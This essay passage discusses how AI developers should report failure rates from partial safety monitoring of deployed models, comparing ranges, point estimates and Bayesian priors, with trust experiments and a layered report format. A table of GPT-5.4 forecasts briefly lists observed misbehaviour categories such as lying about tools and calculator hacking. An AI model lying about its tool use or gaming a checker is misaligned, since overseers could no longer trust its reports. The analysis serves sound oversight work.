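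AI companies often choose early users for other reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The model is one of those under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, and retained traffic is easier to study, but approved partners may use a model quite differently from the public.

Customers may also refuse to let a developer retain their traffic. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic predicted in its risk report that its data retention requirement would be unpopular. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months later. Anthropic plans to let organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control, starting in autumn 2026.

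A developer could keep that privacy arrangement and still learn from a staged release by requiring self-grading for early access. The first stage would need to include the customers with the strictest privacy terms, because otherwise the failure rate in their traffic would remain as uncertain as before.

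## Which form of report is more honest

After deciding whether to release a model, a developer still has to tell regulators and users how often it fails. Whether a range or a single figure is more honest depends partly on what honesty means. An honest report might be one that contains no false statements, one that doesn't imply more knowledge than the developer has, or one that makes claims other people could show to be wrong.

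A report can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the running example, the developer sees 80% of traffic, and the model fails on 40 of every 100,000 messages there. "The failure rate is between 0 and 100%" is true and doesn't overstate what the developer knows, but no evidence could show it's wrong. Evidence could disprove "The failure rate is 40 per 100,000", but that sentence implies that the developer knows about the 20% of traffic it can't see. "We estimate a failure rate of 40 per 100,000" is true even if the actual rate is 70 per 100,000, because it only describes the estimate.

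Most of the arguments about ranges and single figures come from economics and statistics. In AI safety, the open disagreement is mostly about which tests to run. Williams and colleagues argue that most safety evaluations provide little evidence of how often failures will occur in use, but they object to unrepresentative test prompts, not to ranges. Some AI researchers come closer to the reporting question. Kaur wants laboratories to publish an upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to ask whether an action would still be justified at every value the evidence allows, though their main concern is systems that judge people.

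Machine learning researchers have also used the mathematics without discussing which form of report is more honest. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) bounds the outcomes of using a model that no trial has tested. For each patient, the method uses models from past trials that would have made the same prediction as the untested model. Those that predict no better than the untested model overall help set the lower bound, and those that predict no worse help set the upper bound.

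### The arguments for a range

The main argument for ranges is that a single figure for all traffic depends on an assumption about unseen traffic. Readers who see only the figure can't tell what the developer assumed, or how much the figure would change under a different assumption. The figure therefore implies more knowledge than the developer has.

A defender of single figures can reply that the developer need only print the assumption with the figure: "40 per 100,000, assuming that unseen traffic fails as often as seen traffic." Accounting standards support this reply. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) quotes the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, whose framework asks for a "faithful representation" of a company's finances. An estimate can meet that standard without being perfectly accurate if the accountant clearly describes it as an estimate, explains the method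 and its limits, and applies the method without mistakes.

By that standard, a labelled point estimate is honest. But readers can't tell from the label how much the estimate depends on the assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the true rate might be 45 or 4,000. A range with a stated cap on the unseen rate shows them how much it could matter.

Another argument for ranges is that people who disagree about strong assumptions can still agree on conclusions that need only weak ones. Someone who assumes the data are missing at random and a colleague who accepts only the cap of five times the seen rate can both accept a range of 32 to 72.

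This works when one person's assumption implies the other's, which isn't always the case. Suppose one expert thinks unseen traffic fails no more often than seen traffic, which gives 32 to 40, and another thinks it fails between one and five times as often, which gives 40 to 72. A report that satisfies both has to cover 32 to 72. Everyone should accept the no-assumption range of 32 to 20,032, but agreeing on it won't settle many arguments about release. Agreement on a range is most useful when the whole range lies on one side of the limit that matters.

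Some rules also need one agreed number. Manski's example is the US census, which the government uses to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Each state must get a specific number of seats, not a range. A regulator that charged developers a fee for each failure would likewise need a single figure and a convention for producing it. Manski accepts such conventions but sees no reason for the agency that produces the number to present it as free of error.

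He also argues that scientists who want people to trust their claims should be open about what they don't know. That is a claim about how readers react, and the experiments described below give it little support.

### Types of false certainty

Manski calls unjustified precision "incredible certitude" and divides the practices that produce it into six types. The table illustrates each type with an invented sentence that might appear in a safety report or in coverage of one.

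| Type | Meaning | Invented example | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a figure that may not be true | "The model fails 40 times per 100,000 messages," repeated in contracts and later reports | Nobody has checked a fifth of the traffic |
| Dueling certitudes | Different assumptions produce contradictory figures | Developer: "The rate is 40." Auditor: "The rate is 432." | The developer treats unseen traffic like seen traffic, and the auditor treats it like the hard test set |
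| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions to reach a conclusion chosen in advance | "If unseen traffic fails at most eight times as often as seen traffic, the rate is below our limit of 100." | The developer chose eight because nine would have put the top of the range at 104 |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst relies on an untenable assumption to extend a result | "Business customers can expect 40 failures per 100,000 messages." | The developer graded only consumer chats |
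| Illogical certitude | A conclusion rests on a mistake in logic | "The model gave no weapon recipes in 100,000 tests, so it cannot give one." | The 95% upper limit is still about 3 per 100,000 |
| Media overreach | Public reporting is premature or exaggerated | "New chatbot is 99.96% safe" | The figure covers one kind of failure in the traffic the developer could see |

The sentence about a cap of eight would be reasonable if the developer had chosen that cap from evidence before seeing the result. Readers can't recognise this type of false certainty from the sentence alone, so they need to know how the developer chose the assumption.

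Manski's example of conventional certitude is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws. In March 2010 it predicted that a health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and its 25-page letter gave no range for that figure. For the following decade, it gave only "a broad range", between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. Manski finds it unreasonable to be certain for ten years and uncertain immediately afterwards, since the changes in behaviour that made the later years hard to predict could begin soon after the law passed. A safety report makes a similar jump from certainty to uncertainty if it gives the failure rate in seen traffic to several decimal places and covers everything else with a sentence of caveats.

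Researchers can also avoid uncertainty by changing the question. Manski describes medical researchers who focus on whether a trial's result is valid for the patients in the trial, when doctors need to know about the patients they will treat. A developer does the same if it reports a precise failure rate on a fixed set of test prompts. Every statement in the report may be true, but the report will mislead readers who mistake the test rate for the failure rate in actual use.

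### The arguments for a single figure

The best argument for single figures is that outcomes can prove them wrong. OpenAI published both its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the outcomes, so anyone can see how far off the forecasts were. A developer that published only a very wide range would almost never be proved wrong.

However, ranges can be scored too. For a range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, a standard score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. Raising the top of the range by one unit adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 20 if the outcome is above the new top, so it improves the score on average only if the chance of such an outcome is above 5%. The same reasoning applies to lowering the bottom. A forecaster therefore does best with a range that leaves a 5% chance of the outcome on each side, and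 gains nothing by making it wider.

The table shows this score for three of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. A single figure counts as a range of zero width. The other two ranges run from half to twice the forecast and from a quarter to four times the forecast.

| Category | Forecast | Observed | Score, single figure | Score, factor of two | Score, factor of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 538 | 55 | 137 |
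| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 172 | 297 | 743 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 670 | 639 | 574 |

The totals are about 1,380 for the single figures, 990 for a factor of two and 1,450 for a factor of four. Three categories are too few to show which factor is best, and the score heavily penalises a single figure even though its author never meant it as a 90% range. But the score does also penalise a forecaster who gives an overly wide range to avoid being wrong, as the figures for lying about tools show.

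An identified range is a different kind of claim. The rate lies inside it if the stated assumptions hold. Apart from sampling error, an outcome outside the range would mean that at least one of those assumptions was false. If customers later graded their own messages and found that unseen traffic failed at 300 per 100,000, the assumption that it fails at most five times as often as seen traffic would be false. If traffic stays unseen, nobody can score either form of report. OpenAI's record of forecasts and outcomes covers only traffic it could grade, so the argument from scoring supports a single figure for seen traffic but gives little support to one for all traffic.

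Scoring is also harder when forecasters can't attach probabilities to the values in a range. An ordinary scoring rule rewards someone who believes there is a 60% chance of rain for reporting 60%. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, consider a forecaster who believes only that the chance is between 50% and 70%. Each probability in that range gives a different expected score, so the forecaster may have no clear best report. Earlier researchers had proved that no fixed rule of the usual kind can reliably reward truthful reports of such ranges.

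Singh and colleagues solve this by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user might act on the average of the range or on its worst end, and a forecaster who knew which could report only that number. The user therefore announces only how likely each method is, and chooses between them at random. With a suitable scoring rule, the forecaster then does best by reporting the whole range truthfully. A regulator could do something similar by announcing that it will judge some reports by the midpoint of the range and others by the top, but it would still need outcomes to score them against.

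Single figures also make models easy to compare, whereas overlapping ranges may seem to leave the order undecided. If both models would receive the same traffic, the developer can bound the difference between their failure rates directly, as with Models C and D. That method doesn't work for two companies with different users, but single figures can be misleading there too. Suppose one company sees 90% of its traffic, which fails at 30 per 100,000, and another sees 50%, which fails at 25 per 100,000. The second company's model looks better on these figures. But if unseen traffic fails at most five times as often as seen traffic, the first company's overall rate is between 27 and 42 per 100,000 and the second's is between 12.5 and 75, so the evidence doesn't establish which model fails less often.

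### Whether readers need one number

Manski recalls presenting his early work on ranges at a conference in 1988, where the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* also says that most policy makers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers. But complex processes often can't be described with such numbers, it says, and it recommends that scientists look for policies that would work across the remaining uncertainty.

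Manski's psychological reply is that a clinical inability to tolerate uncertainty is rare. He treats it as part of generalised anxiety disorder, which surveys suggest affects 3% to 7% of people at some point in their lives. The reply is weak, because a busy official can want a simple number without having an anxiety disorder.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a more practical answer for officials who want scientists to say only whether something is safe. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the word "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty. If officials define that level in advance, scientists can give a plain yes or no. An AI regulator could likewise define "within the limit" to mean that the top of the range, under an agreed cap, is below 100 per 100,000. The developer's summary could then be one sentence, with the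 range available to anyone who wanted it.

Manski also identifies a case in which it's reasonable to act on one figure and ignore the alternatives. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and an official is 95% sure of the assumption behind the figure. If the assumption holds, the best action scores 0.1 more than the next best. Weighted by probability, switching to another action would lose at least 0.095 if the assumption holds (95% of 0.1) and could gain at most 0.05 if it doesn't (5% of 1), so the official has no reason to consider the other possibilities.

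If the best action's advantage were only 0.02, switching might lose as little as 0.019, and looking further could be worthwhile. Release decisions often resemble this second case, because the everyday benefit of releasing a model a little earlier is small compared with the worst outcome. An official who treats one figure as certain also has no reason to seek better evidence or to release the model in stages.

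### How a range can mislead

A developer can hide a bad result in a wide range. Suppose the failure rate in seen traffic doubles from 40 per 100,000 for an old model to 80 for a new one. The no-assumption range changes from 32–20,032 to 64–20,064. A report that gave only the upper end, rounded to 20%, would be the same for both models. The developer can prevent this by always reporting the failure rate in seen traffic.

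Developers can also choose a cap that produces a comfortable answer, as in the invented sentence about a cap of eight. Single figures have the same weakness, since they rest on the comfortable assumption that unseen traffic is like seen traffic. But a range may look cautious even when the developer chose the cap to fit the limit. A developer could guard against this by registering the cap before grading begins, as OpenAI did with its forecasts. It could also publish the break-even multiple, which is 8.5 in the running example, so that readers can judge whether unseen traffic could be that bad.

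A rule based on ranges can also change how much traffic developers want to see. Suppose coverage falls from 80% to 60% and the seen rate stays at 40. The bottom of the range falls from 32 to 24, because graders have found fewer failures as a share of all messages. A regulator that punished developers only when the bottom of the range was above 30 would therefore reward this developer for looking at less of its traffic.

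If the regulator used the top of the range with a cap of five times the seen rate, the incentive would reverse. The top would rise from 72 to 104 as coverage fell, and the model would no longer meet a limit of 100. That rule would encourage developers to check more messages, but it could also encourage them to weaken users' privacy. A regulator that used it should let customers' own grading count as coverage.

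Even an honest range can confuse readers. Some may remember only that the failure rate "could be 20%", and others may conclude that the developer knows nothing. Both reactions seem most likely with the no-assumption range.

### A stated prior for unseen traffic

A Bayesian analyst would report how probable each failure rate is, which requires a prior for the unseen rate. Let k be the unseen rate divided by the seen rate. The overall rate in the running example is then 32 + 8k per 100,000. The table gives the priors of two invented analysts.

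| k | Overall rate, per 100,000 | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 40 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 56 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 192 | 5% | 10% |

The first analyst's expected rate is about 50 per 100,000, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above 100. The second's is about 57, with a 10% chance. Each distribution gives a best estimate and a probability that the rate exceeds the limit, which a bare range doesn't.

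It can also combine every source of error in one calculation. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on Jessica Hullman's *Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty*, wrote that a Bayesian can represent all the unknown quantities with 1,000 simulations and carry the uncertainty through automatically, but that the result is only as good as the model behind it.

The main objection is that data from seen traffic never correct the prior for k. If p is the seen rate, Bayes' rule gives

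probability of p and k after grading ∝ (probability of the grades given p) × (prior for p) × (prior for k given p).

The grades affect only the first factor, so for any given seen rate, grading doesn't change the probabilities for k. If the two analysts graded a billion seen messages and learned that p was exactly 40, they would still disagree about whether the chance of exceeding the limit was 5% or 10%. An analyst whose prior links k to p would revise their view of k as they learned p, but only because of a link that the data can't test. Mukundan and colleagues likewise write that a prior may select a model without identifying it from the observations.

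A prior can also rule out values that the data allow. Both analysts assign zero probability to overall rates above 192, although the observed traffic is consistent with anything up to 20,032. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) criticises an earlier Bayesian method because its prior might miss possible values, which makes it unsafe to read bounds from its results. The paper proposes a model whose output gives some probability to every value in the identified range and none to values outside it. That would let analysts report a range and a distribution together, though the probabilities inside the range would still depend on the prior.

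A cap on the unseen rate is as untestable as a prior, so this objection doesn't show that ranges are more honest than stated priors. But readers can easily mistake "a 5% chance of exceeding the limit" for a measurement. A developer who publishes such a figure should state the prior and show how the figure changes under at least one other prior that an informed critic would accept.

### Experiments on trust

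The most relevant evidence on how readers react to ranges comes from official statistics. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group instead read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated how certain the figure seemed and how much they trusted it and its source.

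The table gives the combined effects relative to people who saw only the figure. The units are standard deviations, which measure how much people's ratings normally differ.

| Rating | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made people think the figure was less certain, but it had little effect on trust. The effect on trust in the figure was −0.15. If ratings follow a normal curve, this means there is about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the range would trust the figure less than one who didn't. The effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero.

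The team then tested a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain (by 0.19 standard deviations) and had no detectable effect on trust.

Leaving out the central figure may reduce trust. In the third online experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted the number less than people who saw only the figure of 116,000, by about a third of a standard deviation. Giving the range alongside 116,000 had no detectable effect on trust. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make the number seem less certain, so a developer who writes "we estimate" probably hasn't warned readers that the failure rate is uncertain.

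In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. All read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range to figures for current and forecast daily deaths had no significant effect on either kind of trust.

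Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study. Kerr and colleagues cite other work with mixed results. In one study, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths had less trust in scientists, while some studies of earthquake and climate projections found that reporting uncertainty increased trust. One possible reason is that trust has several parts. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent.

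These results undermine both the claim that ranges earn trust and the fear that they destroy it. They may not apply to the widest ranges for AI failures, such as 32 to 20,032, where the top is more than 600 times the bottom. In the range from 17,000 to 215,000, the top is only about 13 times the bottom. The sources in most of these experiments were also official statisticians or researchers, and readers might be more suspicious of ranges from companies with a product to sell.

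Readers may also pay little attention to how wide a range is. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. A developer therefore needs to say in words whether a range is wide enough to affect the decision.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, shared the 2020 findings with its readers. Its *Paper Summary* notes that giving a range makes people less confident in the number, "as it should". A small loss of trust in a figure isn't a drawback if the figure deserved less trust. But the experiments behind this advice used statistics on unemployment, migration and similar topics, and did not test how people read AI safety reports.

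### A report in layers

A developer can publish both a range and a single figure, along with the facts that readers need to check or recalculate them.

| Layer | Running example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Seen rate | 40 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 54 | An auditor can check it by regrading a sample |
| Coverage | 80% of messages | An auditor can check it from message counts |
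| Range with no assumption about unseen traffic | 32 to 20,032 per 100,000 | Shows what the graded traffic alone can establish |
| Range under a named assumption | 32 to 72 per 100,000, if unseen traffic fails at most five times as often as seen traffic | Readers can accept the cap or substitute their own |
| Best estimate | 44 per 100,000, if unseen traffic fails 1.5 times as often as seen traffic | Provides a single number for readers who need one |

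*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which concerns a number itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the evidence behind it. The ranges in the table express direct uncertainty. Coverage is a simple measure of indirect uncertainty, and a small group of auditors could verify it without reading anyone's messages.

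This format meets all three standards of honesty better than a figure or a range alone. The developer makes no false claim about unseen traffic and doesn't hide its assumptions. Later outcomes can contradict the seen rate, and new access to private traffic can contradict the cap or the best estimate.

The no-assumption range is the least useful layer for rare failures. Anyone can calculate it from the seen rate and coverage, and its upper end is the number most likely to alarm readers or make them dismiss the report. It belongs in the technical section, where it can show how much the cap narrows the range. The other four layers should appear wherever the developer gives the result.

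The table's ranges leave out the sampling and grading errors considered earlier. When they are included, the range of 32 to 72 becomes 8 to 151, and the model may no longer meet a limit of 100. Hullman recommends labelling a partial account of uncertainty as incomplete, because readers tend to assume that an interval covers all the uncertainty. A developer that can't bound its grader's errors should write "not including grading errors" beside the range.

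She also warns against reporting uncertainty only in detailed documents that few people open. OpenAI's short summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave the fall in flags without a range. A summary of the running example could include the range and be just as short: "In the 80% of messages we could check, the model failed about 40 times per 100,000. We think the figure for all messages is about 44. It could be as high as 72 if the model fails up to five times as often on unchecked messages. That upper figure doesn't account for sampling and grading errors."

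Many readers will remember only the 44, so the developer needs a fixed rule for producing it. Without one, a developer could lower its best estimate from 44 to 40 without improving the model, by changing the multiple for unseen traffic from 1.5 to 1. Manski suggests a similar rule for the Congressional Budget Office, which could publish a low and a high forecast and choose a point between them by convention.
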